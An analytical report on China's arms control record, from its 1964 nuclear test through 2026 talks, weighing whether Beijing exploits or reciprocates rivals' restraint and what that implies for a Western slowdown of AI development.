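# China's arms control record: does it answer rivals' restraint or exploit it, and what would that mean for an AI slowdown?

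## The treaties, the terms and how to read an episode of restraint

China's arms control record consists of the weapons limits it has accepted, declined or, by some accounts, broken since its first nuclear test in 1964. The record also bears on whether China would slow down too, race ahead or carry on as before if the United States and its allies slowed the development of advanced artificial intelligence. In July, Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, asked whether Beijing would copy a Western slowdown or use it to pull ahead. In September, Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, asked whether China would gain ground or face similar trade-offs over safety. Beijing had just rejected the idea of slowing, though Singer thought that position might change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in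 their own models. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, attributes the technology race to what it considers fundamentally opposed Chinese and American aims for the world order. If that is right, a pause by one side would not remove the cause of the race.

Nobody has yet tried such a pause with AI, but China's rivals have held back on weapons several times, and much of what China did in response is known.

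### Restraint, reciprocity and carrying on

*Unilateral restraint* means that one state gives up an activity without a promise of the same from its rivals, as the United States did when it halted nuclear testing. In 1992 Congress imposed a temporary stop that still allowed 15 more tests, and President Bill Clinton chose to forgo those as well, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign-policy institute. *Mutual restraint* means that two or more states give up an activity together, by treaty or by parallel pledges. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the yield of underground tests, meaning the energy of the explosion, at the equivalent of 150 kilotons of TNT. Mutual restraint can leave much activity untouched. Each country carried out about 300 more underground tests before that treaty entered into force in 1990.

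China *reciprocates* when it accepts a comparable limit after a rival has accepted one, whether or not the rival's decision was the reason. It *exploits* a rival's restraint when it uses the time to gain ground in the activity the rival has given up.

A state can reciprocate a rival's restraint or exploit it, but it can also build to its own timetable, set by its budget, its engineers and its view of what it needs, and pay little attention to whether the rival has paused. Much of the argument about China overlooks this third possibility. As a hypothetical example, suppose a rival has 100 missiles and adds 10 a year, while China has 20 and adds 5. The gap widens by 5 a year. Now the rival stops. If China stops as well, it has reciprocated. If it jumps to 10 a year, it is exploiting the pause. If it goes on adding 5, the gap starts to close, which may look like exploitation to the rival even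 though China's conduct hasn't changed.

If China exploits pauses, a rival's pause would cause it to sprint. If it carries on regardless, a rival that pauses would lose a fairly predictable share of its lead, and ending the pause would not slow China down. To get China to accept a limit in that case, negotiators would have to address whatever need drives its program.

### What the treaties require

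The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five promise not to help them do so, and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty does not limit how many warheads China may own.

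The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. By July 2026 the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), a notice from the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network. It was not in force because 44 listed states must all ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications were still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states as China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed; and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

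The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, or BWC, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspectorate. In its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), the Chinese government calls for a binding protocol that would add verification.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and their use, requires members to destroy their stocks, and provides for inspections of military and industrial sites. According to the white paper, China had received 701 of these inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial facilities.

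### Signature, ratification and moratorium

Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it when it ratifies it. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signature creates a narrower duty to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that never signed can often consent to be bound in one step, by *accession*, as China did with both the NPT and the BWC. China and the United States have signed but not ratified the test ban, so they have only the signatory's duty.

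Both countries also observe a *moratorium* on testing, a declared halt that is not legally binding, so a government can end it at will. President Donald Trump announced on October 30, 2025 that American testing would resume, though his energy secretary soon rolled the announcement back. A treaty in force is harder to leave. Under the CTBT, a member would have to give six months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests", according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). Those six months would give other states time to protest, bargain or prepare.

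States can also disagree about what a ban covers. The CTBT sets no minimum yield. The United States applies the *zero-yield standard*, which forbids any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Experiments that compress plutonium without starting such a reaction remain legal, and SWP counts 34 of them in Nevada since 1992.

### China's main steps, 1964 to 2026

Most of the dates below come from the white paper and from a country profile by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

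| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 16, 1964 | Explodes its first nuclear device and pledges no first use, meaning never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict |
| 1967 | Tests its first full-scale thermonuclear bomb |
| 1984 | Accedes to the Biological Weapons Convention |
| 1992 | Accedes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1993 | Signs the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| January 1994 | Sends the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft treaty on mutual no first use |
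| July 29, 1996 | Conducts its 45th and last acknowledged nuclear test |
| September 1996 | Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
| 1997 | Ratifies the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| June 1998 | Declares jointly with the United States that neither targets its nuclear weapons at the other |
| 2000 | Pledges not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons |
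| 2002 | Brings into force an additional safeguards protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| 2004 | Joins the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports; fails to gain entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime |
| January 2007 | Destroys one of its own weather satellites with a missile |
| About 2021 | Speeds up its nuclear expansion; outside estimates run from 280 warheads in 2018 to 410 in 2023 and about 620 in 2026 |
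| January 2022 | Joins the other four nuclear-weapon states in declaring that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| July 2024 | Calls again for a treaty or joint statement on mutual no first use |
| September 2024 | Launches an intercontinental missile into the Pacific after notifying other countries |
| November 2025 | Publishes its white paper on arms control |
| February 2026 | Faces an American accusation of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which it rejects |
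| Mid-2026 | Tests a nuclear-capable missile with a dummy warhead in the Pacific |
| October 2026 | Discusses reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with the United States |
| November 19, 2026 | Hosts the first three-way summit with the United States and Russia, in Shenzhen |
| December 2026 | Prepares for talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risk |

The entries for 2026 describe events that are still unfolding. The Pacific launch drew an outcry in the region even though China had notified governments shortly beforehand, according to Asia Pacific Report's *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was the side pressing for the visits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in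 February, and Trump wanted a new agreement that would include China. Before the Shenzhen summit, Feng (2026) predicted in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that President Xi Jinping would listen and keep building. Trump conceded afterwards that a deal would be hard to reach but promised to keep working on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin a deal limiting nuclear* (2026). The risk-reduction talks covered in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) are a more modest step than a cap on warheads.

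### Five questions for every episode

A list of dates cannot show whether China was answering anyone. The same five questions, put to each episode, make the cases comparable.

1. What did the rival give up? The American testing halt of 1992 followed 1,054 tests. It also came with a clause, still in force, that lets the United States resume if another state tests. Washington gave up something real, but it kept the data from those tests, its weapons laboratories and a way back.

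2. What did China do meanwhile? The useful comparison is with China's own earlier pace. A missile test during a rival's pause means little if China was testing at the same rate before it.

3. What did China finally accept? A joint statement commits a government to less than a moratorium does. Signature goes further, ratification further still, and ratification of a treaty with inspections furthest of all.

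4. What did that cost it? The same limit can weigh differently on two states. China stopped at 45 acknowledged tests, which it had measured with poorer instruments than the Americans used, and SWP concludes that China has more to gain from new test data than the United States has. A ban that freezes both countries therefore also freezes an American advantage. On the other hand, a state that has just finished a round of tests gives up less by stopping than one caught in the middle.

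5. Could a breach have been seen? The CTBT's monitoring network reliably detects explosions above roughly 500 to 1,000 tons, while the zero-yield standard forbids far smaller ones. In that range a clean record is weak evidence of compliance. The CWC has inspectors to narrow the gap between what is forbidden and what is visible, and the BWC has none.

### Why conduct does not reveal motive

Even all five answers together do not directly establish a motive. Analysts of China's record broadly hold one of three positions. On the *exploitation view*, China treats rivals' restraint as a chance to gain advantage. On the *reciprocity view*, China's own doctrine restrains it, and it joins limits it considers fair. On the *modernization-first view*, China, as the weaker party, puts its own weapons development first and judges every limit by how it would affect that development.

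An event helps to choose between these positions only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose that a China guided by reciprocity had a 90 percent chance of signing the test ban, and that a China guided by modernization had the same chance once it had the test data it needed. The signature then gives no reason to prefer either account. The current nuclear build-up raises the same difficulty. As the Arms Control Association notes, hundreds of new missile silos are hard to reconcile with China's claim to keep its forces at a "minimum level", yet they could also protect its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. We cannot tell from the silos alone which purpose they serve.

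Timing gives some evidence of whether China was responding to a rival. A change in China's behavior can be a response to a rival's decision only if it came after the decision or China saw the decision coming. But weapons programs move slowly. By official American planning figures, the United States would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a fully instrumented nuclear test, and up to five years for tests of a new weapon. What a state does in the first year or two of a rival's pause therefore largely reflects decisions made before the pause began. Two states may also change course together because something else influenced both, as when the end of the Cold War opened the way to a comprehensive test ban for every nuclear power at once.

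A government's stated reason for restraint is weak evidence on its own, but some stated reasons can be checked against the record. The white paper presents China's small number of nuclear tests as a deliberate effort to avoid provoking an arms race. China's later start explains little of the gap with the United States, because China averaged between one and two tests a year from 1964 to 1996, while the United States averaged about 22 a year from 1945 to 1992. These figures don't show whether China chose the slower pace or lacked the resources for a faster one. In other cases, China has given no reason for its apparent restraint. It reportedly last produced highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1989 and plutonium for weapons in 1991, but it has never declared a halt.

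How much a government gives up is usually the better guide to its motives. Almost any motive would lead it to accept a limit on something it no longer wants to do. Far fewer would lead it to give up a program it still needs or admit foreign inspectors to its factories, so we can learn more about its aims from those concessions.

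## The view that China exploits restraint

People who hold the exploitation view doubt that China has often given up anything it valued. Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, apply this view to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that an AI treaty would hold back the United States and leave China free. American officials make a related charge that China built up its nuclear forces while treaties limited everyone else's.

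### Why a treaty might bind only one side

Dodge and Hochberg believe that China wants arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat. When the United States joins a treaty, its courts and agencies generally enforce the terms at home, so American companies would more or less obey. In China, they argue, politics comes before law, and Communist Party members would make sure that Chinese developers did not obey. They cite trade as a precedent, saying that China has taken the access to foreign markets that agreements offer and used its national power to stop its partners from enforcing the other terms.

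The other reason is that China is behind in both the large general-purpose models that AI products are built on and the chips that run those models. It would therefore gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire put the American lead at eight months. He ran policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden.

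How much China would gain depends on the kind of limit. If both countries stopped work for six months and both complied, the United States would keep its eight-month lead. If only the United States stopped, its lead would shrink to two months. China would therefore have to cheat to gain from a joint pause. It would not have to cheat if a treaty instead banned any model more capable than today's best American one, because it could keep improving its own models up to that limit. At its present pace, it would catch up in eight months.

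Dodge and Hochberg also argue that cheating would be hard to detect. The same model can draft legal briefs or write phishing emails, and an inspector would find the same equipment in the building in both cases. They think nobody can effectively inspect or cap computing time, engineering talent or a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the article.) As evidence, they cite leaks in existing export controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services.

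This is in some tension with the policy they recommend of denying China chips, cloud access, software and talent as broadly as possible. If Washington could track those inputs well enough to withhold them, it could also count a good part of what an AI treaty would limit. The two tasks differ, though, because export controls work at the border, while a treaty inspector would need to know what Chinese companies did with the chips they already had.

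They cite Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the political will to enforce it. They say the Soviet Union had an extremely poor compliance record, while American institutions made it impossible for the United States to cheat. They add that a side that breaks a treaty keeps learning about the weapon after the side that obeys has stopped. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* describes another danger, which is that a country can openly leave a treaty. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, against navies that had spent years planning around the treaty.

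These cases show that a treaty can fail through lack of enforcement, secret breach or withdrawal. But none of these states is China, so the cases provide little evidence of how often China has done any of these things. People who hold the exploitation view rely mostly on China's nuclear record for that evidence.

### The American charge about nuclear weapons

On February 6, 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had a relatively small arsenal in 2010, when Washington and Moscow agreed to limit theirs. He said China then "used the opportunity" of their restraint to begin expanding at a historic pace (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, published the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that China's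 arsenal had grown from the low 200s to more than 600 warheads since 2020 and would likely exceed 1,000 by 2030. He concluded that any future agreement must include China.

DiNanno described New START as placing "unilateral constraints" on the United States. In this report's terms, the treaty was mutual restraint between two countries, and China, which had not joined, broke no promise by building. The officials complain that China's build-up took advantage of a limit on others. But by Rubio's dates, the surge began about ten years after the treaty was signed, which weakens the claim that China was exploiting it.

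In *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (2026), Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, makes the same charge about the quality of the weapons. He writes that it is easy to win a race "when only one party is racing". He argues that the United States froze the performance of its warheads when it stopped testing in 1992. China was well behind at the time, but it tested openly until 1996 and, he believes, secretly after that, and it has now reached at least near parity.

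The officials also complain about secrecy. DiNanno said that China's arsenal had no limits, transparency, declarations or controls. His colleague Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, objected that Beijing would not say how large a force it intended to build, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). At the NPT review conference that spring, Yeaw said that Washington had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and testing, as the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon* records. China's disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, replied that China had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks the United States wanted. Sun called them a way of shifting the duty to disarm onto other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*.

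That refusal has since softened, with discussion of site visits and plans for risk-reduction talks. Those who think China exploits restraint can reply that neither step limits warheads.

### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, the case from Dodge and Hochberg and from the officials runs as follows.

1. *Motive.* China's leaders want a different world order from the one the United States prefers, and they accept a limit only if they expect it to improve their relative position.
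2. *Motive.* China is behind in AI, so it gains whenever the United States slows down more than it does.
3. *Capacity to cheat.* American law makes American companies obey a treaty, while the Party can let Chinese companies ignore it.
4. *Capacity to cheat.* Inspectors could not see most breaches of an AI limit.
5. *Capacity to cheat.* Other states often fail to punish the breaches they do see.
6. *Past conduct.* China gained ground in nuclear weapons while treaties and moratoria held its rivals back.
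7. *Past conduct.* China has refused comparable limits on its own nuclear forces and has kept them secret.
8. *Conclusion.* If the United States slowed its AI development, China would use the time to catch up, even if it had promised to slow down too.

The premises about cheating matter only if China signs an agreement. If the United States paused alone, China would have no promise to break, and the conclusion would rest on China's motive and past conduct.

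Premise 3 also proves less than it may seem to, because a party that can tell companies to ignore a treaty can also tell them to obey it, perhaps faster than an American court could. China's political system lets its leaders do either, so predicting their choice requires knowing what they want.

On that question, premise 1 relies on the claim that American and Chinese aims are fundamentally opposed. But rivals with opposed aims can still fear the same thing. McGuire, who is not optimistic about Beijing, thinks both countries have an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to build a biological weapon.

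Premise 6 can be true without supporting the conclusion, because China can gain ground on a paused rival just by keeping to its own pace, as in the earlier example of the two missile forces. A charge of exploitation requires evidence that China sped up partly because its rival showed restraint.

### Disagreements among people who distrust China

McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor and, like Dodge and Hochberg, doubts that it would keep an AI agreement. But they expect China to seek a treaty and cheat on it, while he expects China to refuse any meaningful limit for as long as it thinks it can catch up. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

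McGuire's version fits recent events better. In September, Beijing rejected the idea of slowing AI, although a government that wanted to slow the Americans down had some reason to welcome it. Dodge and Hochberg's main evidence that China wants AI arms control is its 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. By their own description, the plan offers cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. None of these would cap anyone's models, though they suspect that China would use such a body to delay whoever is ahead in AI.

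McGuire also cites the one official AI safety dialogue between the two governments, held in 2024. The United States sent technical experts, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. This is weak evidence of bad faith, since governments often send diplomats to a first meeting. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, criticized the Trump administration on similar grounds for putting its treasury secretary in charge of the next round.

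The recommendations differ too. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as it can and expect nothing from treaties. McGuire would tighten export controls until the American lead reached 18 to 24 months, because he thinks China would sign and keep an agreement if it felt far behind and feared being caught cheating. R Street favors talks without binding limits. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *China's Covert Test May Signal a Shift in Beijing's Nuclear Posture* (2026) suggests that China is moving beyond minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack. The paper still urges Washington to seek a nuclear agreement with Beijing and Moscow.

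President Trump's position is closer to Dodge and Hochberg's. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down. Trump answered a day later that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

### What the view predicts

If the exploitation view is right, China's record should show a pattern that the other two views would not lead us to expect.

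| Kind of episode | What the view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival pauses | China does more of the restrained activity than it did before | China keeps to its earlier pace, or slows down |
| States negotiate a limit | China joins only if the limit costs it nothing, or costs its rivals more | China gives up something it still needs |
| A limit applies to China | China complies where others would catch it and cheats where they would not | China complies where detection is hard |

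China gave up nothing, for example, when it reached an understanding with the United States in 2024 that humans, and never an AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire considers the understanding sensible but not a model for a more demanding agreement, because it does not constrain China's development of AI.

The prediction that China accepts only limits that require it to give up nothing it wants is hard to disprove, because once China has accepted a limit, a critic can always say that it must have given up nothing. To prevent this, a test of the prediction has to estimate what China gave up from what its engineers and generals still wanted at the time.

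The prediction about cheating has a different problem, because a well-hidden breach looks the same from outside as compliance. The best available check is to compare bans that differ in how easily others could detect a breach. If the view is right, credible evidence of Chinese violations should be more common for biological weapons than for chemical weapons, where inspectors make cheating riskier. Evidence of banned nuclear tests should be concentrated at the low yields that monitoring stations tend to miss. The comparison is imperfect, since good evidence is hardest to get where the view predicts the most cheating.

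### The limits that cost China something

The strongest objection to the exploitation view is that China has made real sacrifices in accepting some limits. It stopped acknowledged nuclear testing after far fewer tests than the United States had conducted. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, lists what its weapons designers might still want from new tests: checks on warheads designed decades ago, new designs for multi-warhead missiles and hypersonic gliders, and more yield from a limited supply of nuclear material. China also opened its chemical industry to hundreds of foreign inspections. The government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear proliferation and in transfers of complete missile systems, according to American government reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). If China accepts limits only for comparative advantage, it is not obvious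 what advantage these steps brought.

One reply is that China gained status. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) argues that Beijing echoes the positions of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc that includes most members of the NPT. For example, both call for the test ban treaty to enter into force, although China has not ratified it. This makes it harder for other states to challenge China's record without appearing to oppose disarmament.

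Concern for its reputation may explain why China supports treaties in its speeches. But using that concern to explain why China would give up something valuable lends considerable support to the opposing view. A government that would make such a sacrifice for its reputation cares about more than its lead in weapons, and other states could use that concern to bargain for an AI limit.

The other reply is that China never kept the limits. Schneider argues that China only pretended to end nuclear testing in 1996, relying on a US accusation of secret tests that China denies. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese entities have continued to engage in proliferation, and that the US government has repeatedly complained that Chinese export controls are weak. For instance, a 2019 State Department report found that Chinese entities continued to supply controlled missile items in 2018.

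How far the exports count against Beijing depends on who was responsible for them. If the Party controls Chinese companies as fully as Dodge and Hochberg suppose, it must have tolerated the sales. If the sales happened because officials could not police thousands of exporters, they are evidence of weakness as much as deceit. The danger for an AI agreement would then be that Beijing meant to comply but could not make Chinese companies do so.

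The two replies can both be true, but not of the same limit. If China cheated on a limit, it made no sacrifice that concern for its reputation would have to explain. A defender of the exploitation view therefore has to say in advance which reply applies to which treaty. Otherwise the view will fit any record China could have had.

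## The view that China keeps and answers restraint

Supporters of the reciprocity view regard the burdensome limits China has accepted as typical of its conduct. The Chinese government describes itself this way and credits its restraint to a peaceful national tradition. Outside scholars have argued for the view without relying on China's good character, most fully in Gallagher (2019), *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*. Nancy Gallagher, who ran the Clinton administration's task force on the test ban, thinks China is no more peaceful by nature than the United States.

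### The government's account of itself

In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office claims that China has always exercised "the utmost restraint" in the scale and development of its nuclear weapons, and that it will never join a nuclear arms race. It cites China's no-first-use pledge, its small number of tests, the closure of weapons plants in Chongqing and Qinghai, and the fact that China has never stationed nuclear weapons abroad or promised to defend an ally with them. It also calls China's nuclear policy the most "stable, consistent and predictable" among the nuclear-weapon states. A defense ministry spokesperson repeated those three adjectives in June 2026 when asked about the growing arsenal, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026).

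China's arsenal can grow without a change in its policy. The government promises to keep its forces at the minimum level that national security requires, not at a fixed number. If China wants 50 warheads to reach their targets after an enemy has struck first, and the first strike would destroy three-quarters of its warheads, it needs 200. If the enemy then builds defenses that would stop half of the surviving warheads, China needs 400 under the same policy.

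The white paper's commitment on AI is similarly qualified. The government writes that China does not and will not engage in an AI arms race, but also that it develops military AI in line with global military trends and its own security needs. China's pace would then depend partly on what other countries do.

Beijing wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first. On October 16, 2026, its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that it was unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible to ask China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia at this stage, because its forces were far smaller than theirs. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the speech in *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026).

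Li also said that openness about intentions matters most at present, and gave the no-first-use pledge as an example. Robert Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, offers a sympathetic explanation of China's secrecy in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025). He argues that if China gave up its secrecy, it might be moving away from a defensive posture. A small force survives a surprise attack partly because the attacker cannot find it all. This better justifies hiding where the missiles are than hiding how many China plans to build, although an attacker who knew the total could tell whether it had found them all.

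### Three white papers in thirty years

China published arms control white papers in 1995, 2005 and 2025. Mokry (2025) compared them in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. She found that their nuclear principles had hardly changed, but their tone, range of subjects and description of China's role had changed a great deal. The table combines her comparison with the white papers' wording.

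| | 1995 | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | Cautious optimism after the Cold War | A "crucial crossroads" | Deep crisis, for which Beijing blames "a certain country", the United States |
| Claim about nuclear weapons | "Great restraint" | "Utmost restraint" | "Utmost restraint" |
| Evidence of restraint | A cut of a million troops, low military spending | Further troop cuts, fewest nuclear tests | Fewest nuclear tests, closed weapons plants |
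| China's role | A "reliable force" for peace | A supporter of existing treaties | A "key promoter" of arms control |
| Fields added | | Missiles, outer space | Cyberspace, AI |

China became far richer and stronger over these thirty years but kept its no-first-use pledge. If it had adopted the pledge only because it was weak, it would have had growing reason to drop it. Keeping it is therefore some evidence that the doctrine is sincere.

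China's claim of restraint is less informative because it gives other countries little idea of how many warheads to expect. Beijing used the phrase "utmost restraint" in both 2005 and 2025, even though outside estimates of its arsenal more than doubled between 2018 and 2025.

In *China: Arms Control and Disarmament* (1995), the Chinese government promised not to raise military spending substantially unless it faced a serious threat. By its own figures, it spent 55 billion yuan on the military in 1994. By 2004 it was spending 220 billion, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005). Spending had quadrupled in ten years, before adjusting for inflation, but had risen only from 1.3 to 1.6 percent of the economy. Beijing could point to the modest share, but a neighboring country would have had more reason to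 look at the total.

China's wording on the test ban has also weakened. In 2005 the government said it was working vigorously on the legal procedures for ratification, but in 2025 it mentioned only preparations to implement the treaty. Mokry expects Beijing to offer selective openness and steps to reduce nuclear risk, but to resist any cap on its nuclear forces.

### Gallagher's case

Gallagher argues that China has shown more restraint than it gets credit for. American negotiators look for numerical limits, inspections and weapons data, while Chinese leaders put more weight on declared intentions, rules of behavior and self-control.

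She attributes this to different ideas about power. American strategists tend to rank military strength above economic and political strength, while Chinese leaders weigh the three more equally and so see less use for a large nuclear force. As evidence, she notes that China held military spending at about 2 percent of a fast-growing economy for three decades, although it could have afforded a larger arsenal.

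In her account, China accepts inspections under a treaty but resists sharing the same information without one. During the test ban negotiations, it wanted the international monitoring system to include satellites, because it relied on that system more than the Americans did. The United States, which had its own satellites, considered this a needless expense. China also sought tighter rules on when inspectors could visit a site, because it feared that powerful countries would use the visits to spy.

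Gallagher's most important claim is that China agreed to limits when its leaders believed the other nuclear powers were moving toward its ideas, not when it had caught up with the United States in some weapon. In 1982 China said that if the superpowers halved their arsenals and permanently stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would stop too and join talks on further cuts. She reports that by 1996 China believed the superpowers had essentially met these terms, which helped persuade it to sign the test ban.

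China's arsenal was still a small fraction of theirs, so parity cannot have been its condition. But China delivered only part of its offer. It stopped acknowledged testing, kept improving its weapons, as the other powers did, and did not join talks on cuts. The 1982 terms at least included a figure, whereas in the 2025 white paper Beijing says only that all nuclear-weapon states should join disarmament negotiations "when conditions are ripe", so other governments cannot tell when they have done enough.

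Clarke (2025), writing for the Australia-China Relations Institute, suspects that Beijing may now consider arms control with the United States only after reaching at least parity. If so, the pattern Gallagher found in the 1990s is a poor guide to the next decade.

She also has a more recent example from outside nuclear weapons. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or condone such hacking. Chinese hacking of this kind against American firms then fell noticeably and stayed lower until at least mid-2018, though it never stopped. The agreement didn't cover spying for military or intelligence purposes. It had no inspectors or numerical limits, yet Chinese behavior changed after both sides made the same promise. The drop alone doesn't establish whether Beijing was honoring a rule or avoiding American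 penalties.

The nuclear build-up is harder to reconcile with Gallagher's view. In 2019 she wrote that China had "not (yet)" greatly enlarged its arsenal, and explained that its experts were confident the United States could not destroy its ability to retaliate. Her explanation allows for a build-up if that confidence fell. She mentions Chinese experts who, during George W. Bush's presidency, thought that ambitious American missile defenses might require ten times as many warheads. But outsiders cannot easily check how confident Chinese leaders were around 2020, so they cannot be sure that a loss of confidence led to the build-up.

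### Answers that Washington does not count

China and the United States value different kinds of restraint, so China can answer a rival's restraint in a way that American officials don't recognize. In 1991 Washington and Moscow agreed to large cuts in long-range nuclear weapons and withdrew many short-range ones from abroad. In 1994 China and Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and not to aim strategic ones at each other. To Beijing, those promises limited what both countries could do with their weapons. According to Gallagher, the United States considered no-first-use pledges pure propaganda and compared other confidence-building measures to junk food, because intentions can change much faster than forces. American officials had some reason for doubt, since Russia had revoked its general no-first-use pledge in 1993, a year before its promise to China.

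Under Obama, U.S. officials seriously considered acknowledging *mutual vulnerability*, meaning that neither country could escape the other's nuclear retaliation. Senior officials already accepted this as a fact and knew that saying so would mean a lot to Beijing. But they feared that China would accept the statement and give nothing in return. They held it in reserve as an inducement for China to send senior nuclear officers to talks, which China never did.

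Participants in semi-official meetings between the two countries proposed a more balanced exchange. The United States would promise to preserve the credibility of China's deterrent, and China would promise to keep its arsenal small. Each promise would have addressed the other side's main worry without requiring equal arsenals. The governments never took up the proposal and could not even agree on who should attend official nuclear talks.

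### Predictions that could fail

If the reciprocity view is right, a rival's pause would not lead China to speed up. China's policy would stay the same, and its arsenal would change when the threat to its ability to retaliate changed. A rival that limited its missile defenses would then have a better chance of slowing China's build-up than one that only stopped designing new warheads. If China rapidly expanded its arsenal while the threat to its ability to retaliate was not growing, that would be strong evidence against the view.

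If Chinese policy is as constant as Beijing claims, a rival's pause would change little, because China was already holding back. Gallagher, by contrast, expects China to reciprocate by doing more when its rivals move toward its ideas.

If this view is right, China should also join treaties it considers fair and universal and refuse those it considers discriminatory. Its membership in the chemical weapons ban, which forbids the same weapons to every member, fits this prediction well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to fit, because China long rejected the treaty's division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, then joined as one of the privileged nuclear states. Gallagher argues that the treaty had become more legitimate in Chinese eyes by 1992 because many developing countries had signed it.

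A government can call whatever suits its plans "fair", so a treaty with equal limits would be a harder test. If the United States and Russia offered a ceiling of 1,000 warheads for each of the three countries, China could grow its arsenal by about 60 percent from its current 620 warheads, while the other two would have to make deep cuts. Beijing could still object to the inspections, but it would struggle to call the limit discriminatory.

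### Whether a pledge costs anything

Critics reply that when nobody can check a promise, a government that means to break it would make it as readily as one that means to keep it. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) examines how rivals reacted to Soviet, Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges. It concludes that rivals believe such a pledge only when relations are already fairly good, or when the pledging country's military cannot use nuclear weapons first against them.

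Their finding is about whether rivals believe a pledge, and rivals can disbelieve an honest one. It is still a problem for Beijing, because a larger and more capable arsenal gives China first-use options it used to lack. Mount (2024), who studied American and Chinese views of no first use, thinks the build-up raises serious questions about what the pledge means and how long it will last. Such a pledge can also be empty. According to Gallagher, the Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982 without changing its war plans or training to match.

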